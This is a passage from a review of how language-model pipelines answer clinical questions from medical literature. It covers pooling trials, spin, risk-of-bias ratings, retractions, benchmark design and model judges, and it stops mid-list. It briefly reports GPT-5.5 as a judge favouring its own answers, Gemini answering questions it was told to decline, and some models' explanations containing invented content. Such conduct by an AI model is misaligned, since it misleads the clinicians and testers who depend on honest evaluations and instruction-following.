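| Trial | Patients | Fewer migraine days (95% interval) | Standard error | Weight |
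|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 2.5 (0.5 to 4.5) | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 64 | 2.1 (0.1 to 4.1) | 1.0 | 1 |
| C | 1,600 | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.5) | 0.2 | 25 |

The pooled effect is (2.5 + 2.1 + 25 × 0.1) / 27, or about 0.3 days, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.6, so any benefit is too small to matter. Counting the trials suggests the opposite, because two favor the drug and one does not. A plain average of the three effects gives 1.6 days, which is equally misleading.

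Counting studies can also hide a real benefit. If four trials of 64 patients each find 1.5 fewer days, with intervals from −0.5 to 3.5, none is significant and all four count against the drug. Pooling them gives 1.5 fewer days with an interval from 0.5 to 2.5, which is good evidence that the drug works.

This method assumes that all the trials estimate the same true effect. Trials A, B and C differ by more than chance would easily explain (p ≈ 0.01), so many reviewers would instead use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between trials and weights them more equally. A standard version gives 1.4 days, with an interval from −0.4 to 3.1. The conclusion changes from "too small to matter" to "uncertain", though neither method shows that the drug works. The reviewers should also ask why the small trials did so much better. Perhaps they enrolled sicker patients, or other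 small trials found nothing and were never published. Weighting by precision can't correct for bias, and it would let a large, badly run trial dominate the result.

A language model can extract each trial's effect and standard error and leave this arithmetic to a short program, which will calculate correctly every time. None of the studies discussed here tested this approach. Extraction is probably the weak point, since Koneru and colleagues' models often got statistical results wrong even when given the right paragraph. One extraction error can reverse the answer. If the model enters trial C's standard deviation (4 days) instead of its standard error (0.2 days), the trial's weight falls from 25 to 0.06 and the pooled effect jumps to 2.2 days. The program should therefore check each standard error against the number of patients.

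Tests with conflicting documents have mostly measured whether the conflict makes models' answers worse, rather than whether models weigh the studies properly. In *Contradictions in Context* (2025), five models' answers on health topics had 18.2% less word overlap with the reference answers when the system retrieved the most contradictory documents instead of the most similar ones. Some of that drop may have occurred because the contradictory documents were less relevant.

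Some evidence supports two remedies. *META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ranks and filters PubMed articles by the quality of their evidence before the model reads them, and reports accuracy gains of up to 11.4%. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) helps a system decide when to decline by combining the model's confidence with a detector of disagreement between documents. In tests of six open models, each given a contradictory document followed by a correct one, accuracy on the questions the system answered was 3.6 to 14.4 points higher than with confidence alone, depending on how many it declined. Declining makes sense when one document is wrong, but a pooled estimate and an explanation serve the reader better when two sound trials differ.

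### Spin in abstracts

Some sources describe a treatment more favourably than their results justify, which is known as spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how 22 models respond to spin, using the abstracts of 30 cancer trials that presented the treatment favourably despite finding no significant effect on any main outcome. An earlier research team had rewritten each abstract to remove the spin and had replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A".

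The models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ratings averaged 3.38 points higher for the abstracts with spin. In the earlier study, clinicians and cancer researchers rated the same abstracts, and their ratings differed by only 0.71 points. Every model was more susceptible to spin than the human experts.

Part of the difference between the models' responses to the two versions may be reasonable, because the versions sometimes report different numbers. For example, one abstract with spin highlights a favourable result in women with mildly abnormal smear tests, while the rewritten version gives the non-significant result for all patients. But the experts who read the same pairs adjusted for this much better.

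The models correctly judged whether an abstract contained spin 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 97% of the time, but even the models that detected spin well rated abstracts with spin much higher. The spin also carried over into plain-language summaries. Three models that rated the summaries scored the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had spin.

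Yun and colleagues then tried three ways to reduce the effect. They repeated the experiment on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to write the versions without spin. The table shows how much higher the models rated the treatment when the abstract had spin.

| Prompt | Cancer trials | Other specialties |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the benefit | 3.38 | 1.99 |
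| The same, with the model's own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| The same, with the correct verdict on spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Look for spin, then rate the benefit, in one prompt | 1.14 | Between 1.05 and 1.99 |

The last prompt is the most practical, since a pipeline won't have the correct verdicts. In one example, it lowered GPT-4o Mini's rating from 7 to 4 for the abstract with spin but only from 3 to 2 for the one without, so it doesn't simply make a model more negative about everything. This is good evidence for asking a model to look for spin before it interprets a trial, although Yun and colleagues measured ratings rather than full answers to clinical questions.

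More elaborate requests for appraisal can backfire, as one may have done with DeepSeek V3 on MedEvidence.

Spin detection alone can work very well. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a model scored 60 abstracts four times each. It identified all the abstracts with spin and 91% of those without it. It then found possible or probable spin in 45% of 663 psychiatric abstracts.

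Researchers sometimes switch outcomes, playing down their planned primary outcome and promoting one that turned out better. With the full text, a system can also check for this by comparing the primary outcome in the methods section with the outcomes in the abstract. It must decide whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome, which can require medical knowledge, for example that "log HbA1c" is a measure of "glycaemic control". Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) tested this step in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*. Three small open models voting together reached an F1 of 0.78 on 2,496 pairs of descriptions. Older, specially trained models had scored 0.87 to 0.90, but on a version of the data that still contained duplicates. About one in ten of the language models' explanations contained invented content, so they aren't reliable.

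### Judging risk of bias from full text

Abstracts rarely give enough detail to judge how well researchers ran a trial. Reviewers read the full report, usually with a Cochrane tool called RoB 2. It covers five areas:

1. How the researchers randomised patients
2. Departures from the planned treatment
3. Missing data
4. How the researchers measured the outcome
5. Whether they chose which results to report

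In each area, reviewers answer factual questions, and fixed rules convert the answers into "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". The overall rating is generally the worst of the five area ratings.

Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, gave four models from 2025 the full text of 200 trials, along with their protocols where available. They compared the models' ratings with those in published reviews, using Cohen's kappa:

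κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the 100 trials that reviewers had rated with RoB 2, it ranged from 0.06 for OpenAI's o3 to 0.13 for Gemini Flash 2.0. On 100 other trials, rated with an older, simpler tool, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.39. With RoB 2, most of the models found at least some concerns in most trials. They were poor at identifying the trials that reviewers had rated high risk, with o3 identifying 55% of them and Gemini only 5%.

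These poor results are hard to interpret because trained reviewers typically reach a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20 with each other on RoB 2, so a model that made excellent judgements could still score badly against them. The models were also inconsistent with themselves, with kappas of 0.34 to 0.52 between two runs on the same trials.

Breaking a risk-of-bias assessment into steps helps some models. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, used 626 expert RoB 2 assessments of 201 trials. Models rated each area of bias directly and, separately, answered the factual questions so that a program could apply the official rules. The table shows how often each method's ratings matched the experts'.

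| Model | Direct rating | Answers converted by rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% | 66% |
| GPT 5.1 | 55% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 58% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35% | 58% |

Applying the rules with code improved six of the eight models and didn't harm the other two overall. The gain was much larger for weaker models, which often gave ratings that contradicted their own answers. The code takes almost no computation to run, and a reader can see which answer led to a poor rating. Even the best combination disagreed with the experts on nearly three ratings in ten.

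Huang and colleagues also report that 32% to 48% of the ratings in a second test were "blind guesses", correct ratings for which the model hadn't quoted the experts' evidence. That figure depends heavily on how closely the quotation had to match the experts' evidence. For Gemini 3 Flash, it ranged from 3% with a loose match to nearly 47% with a strict one. A model may have quoted a different sentence that was just as good, so the figure isn't strong evidence of guessing.

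A person can review the individual answers before they affect the final rating. *ROBOTO2* (Hevia, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows a draft answer to each question with supporting passages from the trial report and lets the reviewer correct it. Such review suits a systematic review better than a clinician who has three minutes, but a pipeline could store the checked ratings and reuse them whenever it retrieves the same trial.

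### Retracted articles

A journal retracts an article when it no longer considers it reliable, for instance because the data were fabricated. The text may still look sound, and old copies often have no retraction notice.

*Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini on 217 widely discussed articles that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. The model evaluated the quality of each article 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and the model gave 190 of the articles relatively high scores.

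The prompt didn't ask about retraction, so the model might have been able to identify the retracted articles without mentioning it. To test this, Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 of the retracted articles and asked directly about retraction. Journals had retracted all of them well before the models' training data ended. The models still answered "not retracted" for 82% to 88% of them, and when they correctly identified a retraction, they usually gave the wrong reason. Only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers about sound articles wrongly called them retracted.

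Search alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles in mid-2025. For each article, they requested an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the article, and asked whether it had been retracted and why.

| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct | Articles that appeared in topic overviews without a warning |
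|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Consensus | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| SciSpace | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

The research tools did worst, perhaps because they rely on their own databases, which may not pick up new retractions. The scoring was strict, so an answer that called an article "heavily criticised" counted as wrong.

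A tool that uses few retracted articles in its answers may not be checking for retractions. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, ChatGPT-4o based its answers on retracted stem-cell articles for 74 of 93 questions, Grok 3 for 53 and DeepSeek for one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which article a question was about, so DeepSeek may have failed to find the retracted articles.

The obvious remedy is to look up each article's identifier in a list of retractions, such as the Retraction Watch database, before the model reads the article. Labenbacher and colleagues call for such checks, but neither they nor the other researchers tested one. I would still add one to any pipeline, because it replaces a judgement that models make badly with a lookup. The system should repeat the lookup each time it writes an answer, since a journal may have retracted an article after the system stored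 it. The lookup will miss very recent retractions. It will also miss an otherwise sound review that included a retracted trial in its pooled result, unless the system also checks the studies in the review.

### Whether newer models do better

The strongest evidence that newer models do better comes from risk-of-bias assessment. In Huang and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts on 68% of direct ratings, compared with 37% for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only three points when a program applied the rules, so it was already following them fairly well. Newer models still varied, with GPT 5.1 scoring well below Gemini 3 Flash.

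The evidence on retractions is more limited. ChatGPT 5 handled two more articles correctly than ChatGPT 4, which could easily be chance. A current model that searches the web before answering should do better than Thelwall's offline models if it looks for a retraction notice.

The 22 models that Yun and colleagues tested on spin all date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may well be less susceptible, but better detection alone is not enough reason to assume so, because models that detected spin well were still swayed by it.

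## Scoring answers: reference answers, automatic metrics and judges

To measure how often a system is right, a tester needs reference answers, answers treated as correct for scoring. They usually come from systematic reviews, experts or examinations.

A systematic review provides a reference answer that specialists worked out from the evidence available when they searched. If a large trial later reverses the conclusion, a system that finds the trial will give a better answer but be marked wrong. The reviewers may also have missed studies, and testers often take the answer from the review's abstract, which may be vaguer or more favourable than its results.

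Experts can answer questions that no review covers, but they may disagree or rely on a guideline that has since changed. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make outdated answers easier to find. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* describes their Chinese-language test, Med Evidence Bench, which has 1,536 items. Physicians broke each expected answer into scoring criteria and linked every criterion that contains a medical claim to a passage in a particular version of a guideline or other source. When a guideline changes, a tester can look up the criteria that depend on it, although Zhao and colleagues haven't yet tried this across successive versions.

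Exams have clear answer keys, but they no longer separate the best systems. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that an OpenEvidence model scored 100% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Zhao and colleagues tested ten systems, and each got at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice guideline questions right. On open-ended questions about laboratory reports, the same systems earned only 18% to 45% of the available points.

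Any answer key can contain mistakes, so experts should check the key as well as the systems' scores. Oncologists did both in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a test of cancer treatment decisions. Questions that every model gets wrong, like the 53 in MedEvidence, are a good place to start checking the key.

### When the search finds the source of the answer

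If a reference answer comes from a published review, the search may return that review, and the model can copy its conclusion. A reader would be happy with this, but the score is then weak evidence of how well the pipeline handles questions that no review has answered, which are the ones that most need a pipeline.

Lozano and colleagues dealt with this leak when they tested Clinfo.ai, their pipeline that reads abstracts. They searched PubMed for systematic reviews whose titles ask a question. Two of the researchers then took each answer from the results and conclusions in the review's abstract, leaving out any description of methods. The resulting dataset, PubMedRS-200, has 200 questions. The published scores cover 146 of them and compare three ways of searching:

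1. **Restricted by date.** The system can use only articles published up to the day before the review came out.
2. **Source review removed.** The system can use articles from any date, but the researchers delete the source review if the search finds it.
3. **Unrestricted.** The system can use anything, including the source review.

| Search | Precision | Recall | Questions for which the search found the source review |
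|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted by date | 0.224 | 0.057 | 0% |
| Source review removed | 0.186 | 0.064 | 0% |
| Unrestricted | 0.162 | 0.052 | 96.5% |

The unrestricted search nearly always found the source review, as expected when the question is the review's title. A question in a clinician's own words would probably match the review less well.

Lozano and colleagues calculated Clinfo.ai's recall of 0.057 (5.7%) against every article that a review cited, not only the studies it included. If a review cited 60 articles, 12 of them included studies and the rest background or methods, a search that found all 12 and nothing else would have a recall of 20%. Clinfo.ai's recall therefore can't be compared with the recall of 50% to 85% on CLEF TAR, and we can't tell from it how many of the included studies Clinfo.ai found.

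Neither safeguard fully prevents leakage. Removing the review leaves later guidelines and editorials that repeat its conclusion. A date limit excludes those, but the review may have been in the model's training data. Lozano and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answering without any sources, did not do substantially worse on questions from reviews published after September 2021, so memorised reviews probably weren't a large problem there. The safest design combines a date limit with reviews published after the model's training data ends.

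### Word overlap and learned metrics

The cheapest way to compare an answer with a reference answer is to count the words they share. ROUGE-L, a common metric of this kind, finds the longest sequence of words that appear in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. If that sequence has *L* words, the reference answer *m* words and the system's answer *n* words, then recall is L/m, precision is L/n, and their F1 is

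ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n).

If the reference answer is "The drug reduced flares but raised liver enzymes", the false answer "The drug reduced flares but lowered liver enzymes" shares seven of its eight words and has a word-overlap F1 score of 14/16, or 0.88. The accurate answer "Patients taking it had fewer gout attacks but more signs of liver damage" shares only "but" and "liver", and scores 4/21, or 0.19.

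Learned metrics use a trained model to recognise similar meanings or to predict a quality score. Lozano and colleagues used several, including UniEval. It rates a text's coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with a source, then averages the four scores. The table shows some of the results, with Clinfo.ai's synthesis and its short answer scored separately.

| Answer | Fluency | Consistency | Overall |
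|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without sources | 0.947 | 0.694 | 0.872 |
| GPT-4 without sources | 0.942 | 0.655 | 0.860 |
| Clinfo.ai short answer, restricted search | 0.954 | 0.787 | 0.858 |
| Clinfo.ai synthesis, restricted search | 0.893 | 0.394 | 0.788 |
| Clinfo.ai short answer, unrestricted search | 0.955 | 0.810 | 0.880 |
| Elicit | 0.743 | 0.352 | 0.713 |

GPT-3.5 with no sources had a higher overall score than every retrieval output except Clinfo.ai's short answer when the source review was available, and that answer's lead over GPT-3.5 is small enough to be chance. Lozano and colleagues concluded from all their metrics together that retrieval helped slightly, but this metric doesn't support that.

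GPT-3.5's higher overall score than the restricted synthesis doesn't show that its answers were better. Half of the score is for coherence and fluency, and a false answer can get full marks for both. Nearly all of GPT-3.5's lead comes from consistency, which UniEval measured against the text of the source review. The synthesis could lose points for accurately describing a trial that this text didn't mention, while a general statement from memory might fit the review well.

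Which system ranks first can also depend on the metric. Of all the systems, Elicit had the highest ROUGE-L score (0.218) but the lowest overall UniEval score.

### Claim-by-claim faithfulness

A faithfulness metric needs no reference answer. A model splits the answer into separate claims and checks each one against the retrieved text. The score is the fraction of claims it finds supported.

A faithfulness score depends on which claims the scoring software counts as faithful. In Bal and Puhan's comparison of search methods, answers written with retrieved abstracts scored between 0.893 and 0.902 for faithfulness, while answers written without documents scored 0.978. Bal and Puhan explain that their software passed any claim that didn't contradict the retrieved text, so answers written without documents had nothing to contradict. Those answers scored only 0.287 for relevance to the question,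 compared with 0.658 to 0.701 for answers written with abstracts.

A better metric would pass only claims that the text supports and give no score when there is no text. It would still miss omissions, so a tester also needs to count how many of the must-have statements an answer includes.

A faithfulness score can fall because retrieval changed, even if the model uses its sources as well as before. In a 500-question test, Guo (*The Deterministic Horizon*, 2026) found that a widely used faithfulness metric changed about as much when only the retrieval changed as when only the writing did.

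### Checking a model judge against clinicians

A model judge can recognise a paraphrase that ROUGE-L would miss, and it costs far less than a clinician. But it can be far too lenient, as the automatic judge was with GPT-5's citations in BioGen. Before relying on a judge, a tester should have clinicians score a sample of the same answers, then compare how closely the judge agrees with the clinicians to how closely they agree with each other.

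Model judges seem to do best on narrow yes-or-no decisions. Zhao and colleagues had a model decide whether each answer met each criterion, and three physicians who hadn't helped write the criteria made the same 1,296 decisions. The model's kappa with the physicians' majority vote was 0.86. The physicians' average kappa was 0.81 when each was compared with the other two, with a fourth physician settling disagreements.

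The two figures use different reference votes, so they don't show that the model is a better judge than a physician. All the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the judge may do worse on another model's style. The judge's kappa was only 0.70 on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly, which was also where the physicians agreed least.

Overall quality is harder to judge. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed physicians pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The physicians compared the answers on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs, including their own answers.

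To compare the resulting rankings, Feng and colleagues used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four systems make six pairs, so the five measures give 30 pairs. The last column converts each average tau into a count of those pairs.

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order |
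|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| All three models together | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

A random ordering of the systems would get about 15 pairs right. The models usually ranked the same system first as the physicians did, but ordered the others differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and usefulness.

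The physicians weren't consistent with each other either. Their kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the measures, even with partial credit for near agreement, and 0.09 on ease of checking. This disagreement probably doesn't explain all of the mismatch, because a ranking averages many comparisons, which removes much of the noise.

Using a panel of judges doesn't reliably solve the problem, as the third row of the table shows. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models, including the one that wrote the answers, score medical answers for seven kinds of harm and took the median. One model's scores for social harm, such as stereotyping, were about twice the panel's average, while another's scores for misinformation were 0.4 times the average. A median limits the effect of one or two extreme judges, but it can't correct a bias that most of them share.

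Favouritism seems to matter less when there is a clear correct answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) used a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini model to mark short factual answers, and the three agreed on 98.9% of them. In early runs, the GPT judge cast the deciding vote for an OpenAI product in only one of 544 cases. This is another reason to replace "Which answer is better?" with a list of specific facts to check.

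A judge may also favour whichever answer it reads first. Feng and colleagues randomised the order, which stops this from helping any one system overall. To measure the effect, a tester can show the judge each pair in both orders. If it picks the first answer both times, its verdict depended on position, and the pair should count as a tie.

Length has a similar effect. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for shorter and longer answers to the same questions, each extra 1,000 characters raised the score by about 0.058 on a scale up to 1. Some of that increase is justified, because a longer answer can contain more of the required facts. Human judges may also respond to length. Physicians rated every system's accuracy higher when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5, which came last, wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

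In *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026), developers compared their own long COVID chatbot with OpenEvidence on 50 questions, using GPT-4o as the only judge. The chatbot averaged 4.31 out of 5 and OpenEvidence 4.27, which the developers reasonably called comparable quality. But without clinicians' scores to check GPT-4o against, it is unclear whether it would have detected a serious error in either system's answers.

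### Penalising wrong answers more than declining

Under ordinary accuracy, a wrong answer and a refusal both score zero, so a system can only gain by guessing. Do Rosario and colleagues instead give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −*k* for a wrong answer:

score = share correct − k × share wrong.

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and declining to answer scores 0, a system with probability *p* of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average by answering. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than k/(k + 1), so with *k* = 4 the system should answer only if it is more than 80% sure.

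PaperQA2 got 66% of the LitQA2 questions right and about 12% wrong, so with *k* = 4 it would score 0.66 − 4 × 0.12 = 0.18. A system that answered every question and got 72% right would have higher accuracy but would score 0.72 − 4 × 0.28 = −0.40.

Do Rosario and colleagues applied this rule to three commercial products that answer questions from uploaded documents. They asked 1,000 general-knowledge questions three times each. For 18 of these, the documents didn't contain the answer, so the right response was to decline.

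| Product | Correct | Declined | Score with *k* = 4 | Answered when the documents lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.79 | 98% |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.86 | 22% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 | 17% |

Gemini had the highest accuracy, but OpenAI's product did best when wrong answers were penalized. Gemini answered almost all of the unanswerable questions, even though it was instructed to decline them. Those answers were scored as wrong, including the 33 out of 53 that were true. This scoring makes sense for testing whether a product keeps to its documents, but it understates the product's accuracy.

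The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, though their product came last on the penalised score. The test contained few unanswerable questions and no medical literature. A biomedical version could use a fixed collection of articles, remove the only trial that answers a question, and check whether the system reports that the evidence is missing.

### Weighting errors by possible harm

A tenfold overdose is a worse error than a wrong publication year, but a score that penalizes all errors equally doesn't distinguish them. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) weights errors by severity. Its test uses 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists rated the balance of benefit and harm for 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. A system loses points for recommending a harmful action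 or leaving out a necessary one, and loses more if the possible harm is worse.

If, for example, a tester deducts 1 point for a mild error and 10 for a severe one, an answer with three mild errors loses 3 points, while an answer whose only fault is omitting an urgent blood test loses 10. These weights are value judgements, so the tester should also report the number of errors at each level. At least two clinicians should rate the severity of some of the same errors, as in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), so that the tester can measure how much they agree.

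Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than with even the worst system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

A safety score that mainly looks for dangerous statements will therefore miss most severe errors. In Med Evidence Bench, a listed safety-critical error reduces the whole item's score to zero, but such errors were rare. The ten systems averaged 0.976 for safety, but on the laboratory reports they averaged only 0.160 for recommending the right next steps. Zhao and colleagues warn that the high safety scores don't mean the answers would be safe to use.

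### Evaluations of tools that clinicians use

Much of the research on deployed tools concerns OpenEvidence, whose references generally exist. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations in the tool's answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. The study didn't test whether the cited articles supported the answers.

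Some answers are certainly wrong. According to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), pharmacists found that an AI clinical tool's answers included a dangerously high dose of a heart drug and a summary of research that didn't apply to a question about miscarriage. Selected cases like these are examples of what can go wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often such errors occur.

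Studies disagree on whether specialised tools beat general models. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone in which general models did better than OpenEvidence and a tool from UpToDate. Feng and colleagues found the opposite. The table compares these two studies with the two benchmarks.

| Evaluation | Questions | Basis of the scores | Result |
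|---|---|---|---|
| Oermann and colleagues | 500 benchmark questions and 100 from physicians | Three model judges for the first set, 12 physicians for the second | General models did better |
| Feng and colleagues | 620 from OpenEvidence users | Preferences of 149 physicians | OpenEvidence did better |
| Wu and colleagues | 1,100 specialist consultation cases | Specialists' ratings of possible actions | Four clinical tools did better than general models |
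| Zhao and colleagues | 1,217 open-ended items in Chinese | Model judge applying physicians' criteria | OpenEvidence came first of ten on laboratory reports and seventh on standard scenarios |

The studies may disagree partly because their questions came from different sources. Feng and colleagues note that the physicians' questions in the NYU study came from a hospital version of ChatGPT, while their own came from OpenEvidence. In each study, the winner was the same kind of product the questions came from. People may learn which questions a tool handles well and take the others elsewhere.

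One strength of the study by Feng and colleagues is that physicians judged questions in their own specialty without knowing which system had written each answer. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. For Claude and Gemini, losses exceeded wins by about 2 points, and for GPT-5.5 by 21. On questions from another source, HealthBench, OpenEvidence's margin fell to 14.1 points but remained significant.

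However, OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, and only 149 of the 12,000 it contacted completed the evaluation. They took a median of 127 seconds per comparison, which is hardly enough time to read two answers and check their references. In the main analysis, they had to choose the answer with better sources without seeing the citations, though the overall results were similar for physicians who did see them. The study is good evidence that physicians prefer OpenEvidence's answers to questions from its own users, but weaker evidence that those answers are more accurate.

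The results from Wu and colleagues depend less on first impressions, because specialists rated the possible actions in advance and most of the test cases were private. They are probably the best evidence that clinical retrieval tools can beat general models. But the cases came from one academic medical centre, and in a smaller check the products scored lower when people used them by hand than when researchers queried them through software.

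OpenEvidence's mixed results on Med Evidence Bench are harder to interpret because the scoring often required an answer to name a Chinese guideline, and because Zhao and colleagues didn't give the general models a retrieval system.

Other evaluations are weaker. In Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), physicians who had a preference favored the company's own DoxGPT more than twice as often as its rival. The physicians chose their own questions, and in 67% of the comparisons they rated the answers nearly the same or one only a bit better. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians rated about 88% of OpenEvidence's answers completely or almost entirely accurate, but they also wrote the study and didn't compare OpenEvidence with another tool. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early studies, found that the tool did best on structured,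 guideline-based questions and that its accuracy varied in complex cases.

All of these studies test finished products, so they can't show whether better search, access to full articles or better writing explains a difference. The products also change, and Feng and colleagues could identify the OpenEvidence system they tested only by date because it had no version number.

Many evaluations use questions unlike those clinicians ask. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of a study in *JAMA*, reports that 33.1% of clinicians' questions to OpenEvidence were about treatment and 13.9% about diagnosis, whereas most published evaluations test diagnosis or examination questions. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of the questions were outside the clinician's own field. Clinicians asking outside their field may be less able to spot an error than the specialists who rated answers for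 Feng and colleagues.

A good answer also has to change what the clinician does. Wu and colleagues randomised the resources that 101 physicians could use for each of six written cases. Physicians wrote better management plans with access to GPT-5.4, but they often left out the model's good suggestions and still scored lower than many AI systems alone. The study scored only the written plans. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, thinks there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

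## Tracing an error to the step that caused it

Suppose pipelines A and B each answer 62% of a test's questions correctly, and neither gets any right without finding the needed evidence. A finds the evidence for 65% of the questions and answers 95% of those correctly. B finds it for 95% and answers 65% of those correctly. Although their scores are the same, A needs a better search and B needs a better model or prompt.

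A change in the score is also hard to interpret. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that better retrieval did not always improve answers, possibly because extra passages make the right one harder to pick out. A team that improves its retrieval and sees no gain might wrongly conclude that its original retrieval was fine.

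### Measures for each step

To find which step caused an error, a tester has to examine the output of each step. In a Yale-led study, Kim and colleagues used the same must-have statements at every step, so they could follow a single fact from the search to the answer. They counted a passage as relevant if it fully or partly supported at least one must-have statement. In the table, *k* is the number of top-ranked passages that the tester examines.

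| Step | Measure | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Precision at *k* | Share of the top *k* passages that are relevant |
| Retrieval | Miss rate at *k* | Share of questions for which none of the top *k* passages is relevant |
| Retrieval | Coverage at *k* | Share of must-have statements that at least one of the top *k* passages supports |
| Citation | Precision | Share of the cited passages that are relevant |
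| Citation | Recall | Share of the relevant retrieved passages that the answer cites |
| Answer | Factuality | Share of the answer's statements that are true |
| Answer | Completeness | Share of the must-have statements that the answer contains |

Factuality and completeness also have all-or-nothing scores. An answer with nine true statements and one false one gets 90% for factuality when each statement is scored separately, but zero when the response is scored as a whole.

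### A worked case with ten facts

Suppose someone asks whether a patient with gout and moderate kidney disease should take the drug from the invented trial. Experts write ten must-have statements, and the search returns 16 passages. The model cites passages 1, 3, 5 and 10.

| Must-have statement | Supporting passages | Cited | In the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The drug reduces flares during treatment | 1, 6 | Yes | Yes |
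| 2. 25% of patients on 100 mg had a flare, compared with 50% on placebo | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3. The trial's patients had moderate kidney disease | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The benefit ends when treatment stops | 3 | Yes | No |
| 5. On 100 mg, 15% of the patients tested had raised liver enzymes | 9 | No | No |
| 6. A quarter of that group had no liver test | 12 | No | No |
| 7. Doctors should test the liver before starting the drug | None | No | Yes |
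| 8. No trial has followed patients for more than a year | None | No | No |
| 9. The drug interacts with a common blood thinner | None | No | No |
| 10. Patients with severe kidney disease need a lower dose | None | No | No |

Five of the 16 passages are relevant, so precision is 31%. They support six of the ten statements, so coverage is 60%. Keeping only the top four passages would raise precision to 50% but lower coverage to 40%, which is the usual trade-off. The answer cites four passages, two of which are relevant, so citation precision is 50%. Those two are among five relevant passages, so citation recall is 40%. Completeness is 40%.

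The answer omits six facts, for three different reasons:

- **Not retrieved:** statements 8, 9 and 10. The remedy is a better query or a larger collection.
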